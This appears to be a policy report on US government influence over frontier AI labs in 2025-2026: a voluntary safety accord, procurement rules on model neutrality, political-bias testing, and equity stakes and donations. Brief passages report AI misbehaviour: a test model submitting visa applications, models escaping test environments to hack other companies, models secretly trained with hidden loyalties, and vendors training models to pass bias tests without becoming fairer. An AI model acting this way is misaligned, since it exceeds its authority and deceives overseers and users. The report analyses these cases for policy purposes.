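1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
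2. **Internal checking.** A team inside the company verifies that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

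Accounts of who signed differ, partly because Trump told reporters that a large group of AI leaders had signed. The signature page has only six names besides his own: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed instead of Altman. According to Stan, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch but did not sign. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) also lists Alex Karp of the software company Palantir among the guests who did not sign.

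Microsoft and Amazon both do a lot of business with the government, so their decision not to sign is some evidence that companies could stay out. It would be stronger evidence if it were clear that officials had asked them to join.

The external audit and the board committee could make a difference if the auditor sees enough and the directors are willing to act. But the accord has no timeline or penalties, and the reports go to the company's own directors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

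Reactions to the accord depended mostly on what people thought should follow it. The libertarian Cato Institute published a largely favourable view of it as a path towards self-regulation, with some questions still open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on internet policy, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

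### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Johnson said it was voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it would not in itself be illegal for a company to skip the external audit it promised.

Employees, investors and journalists can still hold a company to a public promise, and the other signatories can raise it at their regular meetings. A promise can also have indirect legal effects, because federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, regulators or shareholders might have a case, but a phrase as vague as "robust internal controls" would be much harder to challenge.

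The President's opinion may matter most to the companies, because the accord does not specify who decides whether a company has broken it, as a court would for an ordinary contract. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the industry, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. In the meantime, he can decide which companies have behaved badly, and his administration can respond with contracts, licences or investigations. The accord's vagueness gives companies more freedom than a precise rule would, but also makes it harder for them to prove that they complied.

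### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump then named four officials to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the government's personnel office that year; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic.

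The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord.

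That week the leaders also told AI companies to report incidents promptly and correct them properly, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The government has good reason to want these reports. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, the victim needs to know quickly, and so do other labs that may be about to make the same mistake. A lab worried about its reputation might otherwise wait until it had a full explanation.

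But the leaders' demand had no rule behind it, and according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Labs therefore have to guess which incidents are serious enough to report, how soon to report them and what happens if officials find their response inadequate. Anthropic would also be giving evidence of its failures to Michael, who helped exclude it from military work and could use the reports in the next dispute. Labs would probably report more openly to an office that had no part in buying or banning their products.

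### The case for informal review

Informal review is much faster than issuing a regulation. GPT-5.6 went from a limited launch to a public one in 13 days, while agencies commonly allow at least 30 days just for comments on a draft regulation. Hacking abilities also change with each new model, so a fixed threshold might be out of date before it took effect.

The NSA also tracks how foreign hackers work and which systems they attack, and it can test a model against undisclosed vulnerabilities, which OpenAI could not do alone.

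Kanchwala notes that Amodei and Altman had both pushed for government guardrails, and OpenAI was working with the government on GPT-5.6 before officials asked for a limited release. These requests for oversight make it hard to describe a review as an imposition. But supporting guardrails does not mean agreeing to case-by-case approval, and Altman's memo shows that he did not want such approval to become permanent.

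Officials also made their request to a company that had made a deal with the Pentagon, which is some evidence against favouritism. Axios's source said this was what happened with "models of that caliber".

These arguments support early testing better than they support the rest of the process. The need for speed and secrecy may justify a private call to OpenAI and a classified test, but it doesn't justify officials choosing OpenAI's customers without published criteria or denying that their approval mattered. The White House could have confirmed on 26 June that two of its offices had requested the limit, and given a general reason and an expected end date, without revealing anything about the tests.

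## Government demands about what models say

Officials can try to change the answers a model gives, as well as delay its launch. Changing its answers can affect far more people than limiting its uses, because a lab usually sells the same model to everyone. A student using the model for an essay won't notice a dispute between the Pentagon and the lab over surveillance. But if the lab retrains the model to describe a tax or a President more favourably, the student will get the new description, as will every journalist and civil servant who asks, and none of them can see the instruction that led to it.

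A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A lab can write one for a single agency without changing the model for other customers. How many users a government demand affects therefore depends on whether it concerns an agency's own settings or the training that all users share.

### The 2025 order

In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of 23 July, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

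1. *Truth-seeking.* A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. *Ideological neutrality.* A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

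The exception at the end softens the second principle. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a judgement may be acceptable if the lab declares it but not if the lab hides it.

Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, and a third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Any buyer could reasonably object to these, but DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its definition of DEI includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If a model accurately summarised research on hiring discrimination, it could satisfy the first principle and an official could still decide that it breached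 the second.

### What a vendor must disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo dated 11 December, explains to agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things: the model's acceptable use policy; a summary of its training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

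An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, particularly when the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, any changes the lab made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

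A vendor that breaks the principles gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

This regime is fairly mild, and Hickok (2026) criticises it as too lax, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Paperwork would also be unlikely to expose a hidden loyalty, which is a bias towards some person or group that someone has secretly trained into a model.

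### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, turned the principles into contract language. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with a June draft, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

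| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology named | DEI | None | None |
| Government tests | Methods can stay secret | Methods can stay secret unless officials use the results to justify a penalty | Officials may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose |
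| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap set in advance | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was in one way stricter than the President's order. It banned all intentional ideological judgements, while the order allowed those a user prompts or can see. GSA dropped the ban after companies objected that nobody could comply. One trade group wrote that contractors who only resell or operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

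The final duty is much easier to meet, but officials now have more freedom to suspend a model. The clause also covers how a vendor designs, trains and configures its model, so a lab cannot assume that a special system prompt for government users will be enough. The 2025 order still binds agencies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar who welcomed the change, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the order limits what GSA can do.

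### Measuring political slant

The usual way to test a model's political even-handedness is to send it pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. A grader then compares the two answers. The model is uneven if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, or if it refuses only one of the requests.

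Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is the largest published comparison of leading labs' models in this period. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
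| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic also measured how often models refused to answer and how often they mentioned opposing views. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

The differences among the top four models are too small to mean much. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it found that system prompts can noticeably change the result. The test also covered mainly American politics and only one answer at a time, although a model might drift towards a user's views over a long conversation.

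GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness. They differed most on Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do the task, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. At that rate, two people would disagree about roughly 200 of the 1,350 pairs, so a difference of a few points is a poor basis for terminating a contract.

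Newer models have since replaced all six. In its June 2026 safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described their results on bias and integrity as similar to those of earlier models.

Independent researchers have mostly found that a model's political score depends on how the questions are asked. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models from Google and Alibaba a questionnaire that places people on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales, sampling 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the settings strongly affected their scores. An official who could secretly choose the settings could probably find a version of the test that a disliked model would fail.

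*Clash of Languages* (2026), which uses Anthropic's own grading rules, similarly reports that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. An agency that tests a chatbot in English therefore learns little about what the chatbot tells Spanish speakers. The paper subtracts the score for one side's answer from the score for the other's, so a model that hedges equally on both sides gets zero.

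A model can also look fair because it refuses to answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared answers about legally equivalent international conflicts in which only the countries differed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did well partly because it often refused both versions, and it refused one but answered the other in only 3.8% of pairs. By contrast, excluding pairs with refusals lowered the bias score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B from 4.96 to 3.56, so a substantial part of its apparent bias came from its refusals.

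Other researchers compare models with politicians. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) asked models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and placed them on the same map as the parties. This gives "left" and "right" a concrete meaning, but a model that votes like a party when asked may still answer users' questions fairly.

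Published tests are also easy to train for. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used 3,240 new prompt pairs, generated from the categories in Anthropic's public test, to try to make a small Llama model more even-handed. A vendor could do the same to pass a government test without making its model fairer on other subjects. This risk is the best reason for officials to keep some questions secret, though they could still publish the method and the pass mark.

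### Whether the order changed any model

The clearest candidate is a change to Claude's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported in November, four months after the order, that Anthropic had rewritten the prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to favour neutral terms. Claude was also supposed to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise.

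Most of this work was under way before the order. Anthropic had been training Claude on related traits since early 2024, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and had published bias assessments since February 2025. The order may have affected the wording of the prompt or Anthropic's decision to publicise its work, but the dates don't establish whether it did. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want customers from both parties.

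Anthropic may also have influenced the government. Four weeks after the company published its test, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of the evaluations an agency might request.

Trump's first example closely resembles a failure of Google's Gemini image generator. After public ridicule, Google stopped it from making pictures of people in February 2024, seventeen months before the order. Labs do change their models when users complain, so it is harder to attribute later changes to the government.

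### Who decides what is ideological

The government has a strong case for caring about slant. A model that helps thousands of officials draft letters and summarise evidence could bias their work without any supervisor noticing, and voters did not choose the people who trained it. The order is also public, applies to every vendor and allows different approaches. Trump acknowledged in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

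Critics mostly accept that agencies should test for bias. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because officials could decide that some content is ideological and stop working with a company over it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version of the clause leaves less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did, but still lets an official try to coerce a vendor.

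The danger comes from combining a vague standard with the power to suspend a model at any time. A lab that wants to keep its contracts will try to guess what current officials dislike, and guessing too broadly is safer than guessing too narrowly. Those guesses would change after an election even if the clause kept the same wording.

If a federal employee asks who won the 2020 presidential election, a truth-seeking model has to answer, correctly, that Joe Biden did, although Trump has long claimed otherwise. An official who shares Trump's view might call that answer partisan, but the order contains no exception for facts that a President disputes.

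A paired test, which measures whether a model treats opposing claims equally, could penalise a model for being accurate. If the model writes one essay arguing that the election was fair and another arguing that it was stolen, and adds a correction only to the second, a grader will find more hedging in that essay, even though the correction is warranted because the claim is false.

An answer about who won an election is harder to judge while votes are still being counted. The model should then give the current count, explain which lawsuits are pending and avoid naming a winner too early. But officials and labs could disagree about when the uncertainty has ended. Certification and final court rulings would be better markers than a candidate's concession or an agency's opinion, because they would work whichever party won.

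**Criticism of the sitting President.** The order permits a model to write an article attacking the President's record if a user asks for one, because the user prompted the judgement. The model should be equally willing to attack the previous President or defend this one. If a user asks for a summary of tariff rates and the model adds that the President is corrupt, the government has a fair complaint.

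Most real disputes would fall between these. An employee might ask what a tariff did to prices, and the model might answer that it raised them. The answer is factual and the employee asked for it, but it is bad news for the President, and an official could classify it as unsolicited ideology. One check is whether officials would accept the same answer, with equally good evidence, about the President's predecessor. If they would, they are objecting to the criticism rather than to bias. A vendor could run this check only if it saw the answers that officials had marked as violations.

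### Speech rights

An agency can specify how a model answers the agency's staff or visitors to its website, but the rule against unconstitutional conditions is an obstacle if the agency makes a sale depend on how the lab's public product answers everyone else. Neither the order nor the clause explicitly sets such a condition. But a lab may find it cheaper to train one model to government specifications than to maintain two, and the public would then get the government's version even though no official required it.

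A direct order to make public chatbots neutral would face much stronger objections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the government may not override private editorial choices merely to produce what it considers a better balance of views. A lab could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer questions about abortion or gun control in a particular way.

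The government could reply that nobody at the lab chooses, or even reads, a particular answer. Courts have not settled the point. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But users have their own right to receive information, so a rule against certain political answers could be unconstitutional even if the lab's claim failed. Courts would probably strike down a rule that required officials to decide which answers are too ideological, because it would depend on the viewpoint expressed.

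The President can still try to persuade companies. When Trump signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

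## Ownership, subsidies, donations and personal ties

A government that owns part of a company, or decides whether it can get enough electricity, can influence it without demanding anything. Lab leaders also donate to the President's political committees, and some officials have investments in the industry they oversee. These ties are harder to judge than an order, because a company that pleases the President may want his favour or may simply agree with him.

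### What the government gains from ownership

Between June and December 2025 the Trump administration obtained shares in the chipmaker Intel, a cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China and a veto over some of US Steel's decisions. The deals show what officials could ask a frontier lab for, although none of these companies is one.

**Intel.** On 7 August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of the company. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

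According to the terms Intel published, the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, which was below the market price. It used money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government got no board seat or special access to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%.

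These shares give officials little formal control, but they give the government an interest in Intel's success. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Officials considering a subsidy for one of Intel's competitors now have that investment to consider too. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warns in Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) that such deals shift the government's attention from protecting the public interest to making its investment pay off.

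It is unclear whether the CHIPS Act lets officials turn grants into shares. Intel warned investors that Congress, a court or the executive itself could later find the deal unauthorised.

**US Steel.** A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, a purchase President Biden had blocked. It relied on its power to review foreign investments for national security risks. The share lets the government appoint one director and block moves such as relocating the headquarters, sending jobs abroad or buying American competitors (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). It pays no dividends.

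According to PublicSource, the company's filings give these vetoes to Trump by name while he is President, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other President. The White House responded that the share belongs to whoever is President. But Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that he held the share himself, and he used the letter to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer to the board.

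The veto has been effective without being formally used. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, then reversed course. Transport Topics (2025) reports that the White House said it had intervened "with the threat" of the golden share. Many voters like this kind of influence when it saves jobs, and the local Democratic congresswoman celebrated the result.

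A similar share in a lab could let a President block a model release or a change to the usage policy. Foreign-investment review would offer a legal route only if a foreign investor were buying control or certain other rights. Officials might not need a share. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on such reviews under Biden, told The Spokesman-Review it was unclear why the government needed equity in US Steel rather than just the associated governance rights.

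**Nvidia.** In August 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China if the company gave the government 15% of the revenue. In December he announced a 25% charge for the more powerful H200. Nvidia must bring these chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government collects the charge as a tariff on their import value when they arrive.

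The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out several legal problems with the tariff on these chips. The President relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, but the chips enter the country only because his administration requires it. Export-control law forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government can answer that the tariff applies to imports, might cover some chips that stay in the country, and would not affect chips made in American factories.

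Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the detour only changes where the government collects a forbidden fee. Trump's remarks about the H20 licences support her argument. He had said that if he was going to grant them, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something".

Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could lose the licences if it won. Dong suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs could sue instead, since the chips help their Chinese competitors. But they would be suing the department that also controls exports of their own technology.

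The charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) reports Nvidia's defence that America should want its companies to compete for vetted business, which supports American jobs. The revenue may not last. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that the company stopped shipping the licensed chips in November after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter.

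| Company | What the government obtained | Legal basis | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | CHIPS Act grants and a military chip programme | Profit if the shares rise |
| US Steel | A golden share and one director | Foreign-investment review | Control over plants, jobs and headquarters |
| Nvidia | 25% of the import value of certain chips bound for China | Section 232 tariff | Revenue from approved sales |

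### Proposals for federal stakes in AI labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Lichtenberg (2026) reports. He described a "partnership" that would make the public rich. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed that large AI companies give the government seats on their boards and half their shares. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, criticised Sanders's bill but acknowledged that the idea appealed even to some conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

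Trump said all the major companies would come to the White House to discuss government equity. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that no such meeting was scheduled and that his comments had surprised some labs. Anthropic had not discussed equity with the government, according to a person familiar with its conversations. Several sources thought the idea came from Sam Altman.

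Altman reportedly first raised the idea in 2025. In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported a more specific version, in which every leading American lab would put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Decoder describes the talks as "conceptual", and a person familiar with them told Axios they were very preliminary. A deal would probably require an act of Congress, and the proposal had no agreed terms as of the Axios report.

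A reasonable argument for giving the public a share is that AI developers rely on publicly created data, while most households own little or nothing of the companies that stand to profit. But investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to gain favour with the administration. The offer became public while GPT-5.6 was still in limited release at the government's request.

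A stake would also make officials' safety decisions less credible. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The public might suspect officials of approving a risky model to protect the government's investment, or of delaying a competitor's model to make that investment more valuable. Equal stakes in every lab would largely remove the incentive to favour one competitor, but the government would still profit from faster releases across the industry.

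### What labs need from the executive

Labs need so much electricity and computing power that they deal with the executive even if they never sell it a model. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites to host them. A lab that builds data centres abroad needs export licences for the chips. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that depends on American chips.

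Tariffs could make American data centres much more expensive. The January chip tariff exempts chips for them, but the President can rewrite that exemption. He also let the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, decide which other uses to exempt, so a company that wants relief has to persuade one official.

OpenAI has also sought subsidies. In October 2025 it asked the White House to expand a tax credit for chip factories to cover data centres and other AI infrastructure. The next month, according to Reuters, Altman said the company had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants but not for its data centres. Sacks publicly ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, despite OpenAI's close relations with the administration.

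Companies with large foreign businesses want help against regulators abroad from the US government, which can make trade threats that they cannot. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that would have cost Google and Meta a lot of money, and Canada dropped the tax. When the European Union fined Google €2.95 billion that September, Trump threatened to retaliate with tariffs.

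Mergers and share offerings also go through federal review. OpenAI and Anthropic filed for offerings in June 2026, the same month officials restricted models from both companies.

Suppose a lab is waiting for decisions on a chip licence, a land lease and a share offering, and its chief executive is thinking about criticising the President's trade policy. Even if nobody has threatened the lab, officials could delay any of the three decisions, and the lab would struggle to tell punishment from a normal backlog. The chief executive may decide not to risk speaking out. An official who wanted to use this leverage would have reason to avoid an explicit threat, because the lab could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

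Leading AI companies raise most of their money privately, so a former Trump aide overstated the President's power in telling the Washington Examiner that executives have to "play ball or he can just turn off the money". Google, which designs its own AI chips and earns large profits from advertising, can also tolerate a delay better than a lab that must keep raising money.

Officials depend on the labs too, as the Pentagon did on Claude. A President who damaged a leading lab could also lose investment and jobs.

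### Donations and political committees

AI leaders have given to both parties, though the largest sums have gone to Trump and his allies.

| Donor | Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2020 | A Democratic political committee | $250,000 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans | About $290 million |
| Reid Hoffman, Microsoft director and early OpenAI backer | 2024 | A committee supporting Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris | At least $7 million |
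| Sam Altman | December 2024 | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
| Meta, Google and Nvidia | Around the January 2025 inauguration | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million each |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | September 2025 | MAGA Inc., which supports Trump | $25 million |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million |

Inaugural donations are a weak sign of political loyalty, because companies often give to new Presidents of either party. The Brockmans' gift is a stronger sign, because it was the largest that MAGA Inc. reported for the second half of 2025, when Trump could not run for another term. Brockman told WIRED that his political giving served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity.

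Hoffman's donations show that Democrats have this problem too. In July 2024, soon after Harris became a candidate, Hoffman publicly urged her to replace Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Microsoft. He said he was speaking as an expert rather than a donor, but voters could not separate the two roles.

AI companies and investors also financed rival groups for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future's main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The group supports a single national AI policy instead of different state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state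 legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

Public First Action supports stronger AI safeguards and backs candidates from both parties. Its leaders, the former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million for the midterms. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and by February 2026 was planning to spend $65 million.

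These groups mostly target legislators, but they can also affect a lab's relations with the President. NBC News reported in 2025 that White House aides were angry at Leading the Future because it planned to support Democrats as well as Republicans and had hired a former aide to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader. Donors seeking bipartisan support for their industry had to consider whether the President would see that effort as disloyal.

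### Officials with investments in AI

It is a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. It can do so only if it finds that the employee's investment is too small to be likely to compromise their work. The President and Vice President are exempt from this law.

Sacks joined the White House part-time in 2025 and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House counsel gave him two waivers that year, first for cryptocurrency and then for AI. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related investments, including at least $85 million of his own, and he had sold or begun selling most of his AI holdings.

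In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings didn't give the value of the remaining AI stakes or the dates of his sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had already objected to his cryptocurrency investments, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, cited him as an example of the administration's ethical conflicts.

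Sacks called the report a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which AI investments to sell, and that public service had cost him money. His defenders could also argue that counting companies with "ties to AI" exaggerates the problem, because almost every software company now uses AI, and that if the government turned away everyone with technology investments, it would lose many people who understand the industry.

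These replies are a better answer to the charge that Sacks broke the law than to the concern that his investments influenced his advice. A waiver for small investments is sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether one was justified without knowing how much the official kept. Sacks supported looser regulation and wider chip exports, which could have helped companies in his portfolio. But he had held similar views for years, so he might have given the same advice even if he had sold everything.

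Lutnick passed his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald to his children in 2025. Cantor's affiliate Newmark arranges property deals for data centres, which benefit from the permits and chip policies that Lutnick helps shape.

Trump's family has a more direct link to AI policy. In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trumps, announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion deal. Two weeks later, the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. The New York Times found no evidence that either deal was made in return for the other, and the White House denied any connection. The administration may have wanted to keep the Emirates from turning to Chinese chips, but the family's gain makes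 that explanation harder to trust.

### Do friendly labs get better treatment?

The record is mixed on whether the administration favours its supporters. If it does, labs on good terms with it should do better than others when officials make similar decisions about each of them.

| Company | Relations with Trump | Favourable treatment | Unfavourable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Brockman's donation; Altman's regular access | White House launch of its Stargate data-centre project, January 2025 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
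| xAI | Musk was the largest donor of 2024, then fell out with Trump in June 2025 | Defence contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 | Trump's threat to end Musk's federal contracts |
| Meta | Inaugural donation; $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts | Pressure on foreign digital taxes | Antitrust trial, then an appeal when the government lost |
| Google | Inaugural donation; $24.5 million to settle a similar lawsuit | Tariff threat over its European fine | Government attempt to force the sale of its Chrome browser |
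| Anthropic | Public disputes over AI regulation and military use | Defence contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 | Exclusion from military work and an export order |

The administration took its harshest measures against Anthropic, the lab with which it had the worst relations. But xAI received its defence contract only weeks after Musk's break with Trump, and Anthropic received one of the same size. The government also continued its antitrust cases against Google and Meta after both had given Trump money. Those cases began during his first term, so continuing them doesn't show hostility, but dropping them would have been an obvious favour.

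Five companies are too few to prove a pattern. Officials choosing one lab at random for the harshest treatment would pick the one with the worst relations one time in five. Anthropic also differed from the others in ways unrelated to donations. It refused the Pentagon's contract term and had released a model with unusual hacking abilities. Poor relations may result from bad treatment as well as cause it.

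A lab that avoids trouble by giving officials what they want also looks well treated. OpenAI accepted a limited release, so nobody knows what the administration would have done if OpenAI had refused. Comparing such different cases is less useful than direct evidence about motives, like the evidence Judge Lin relied on when she found retaliation against Anthropic.

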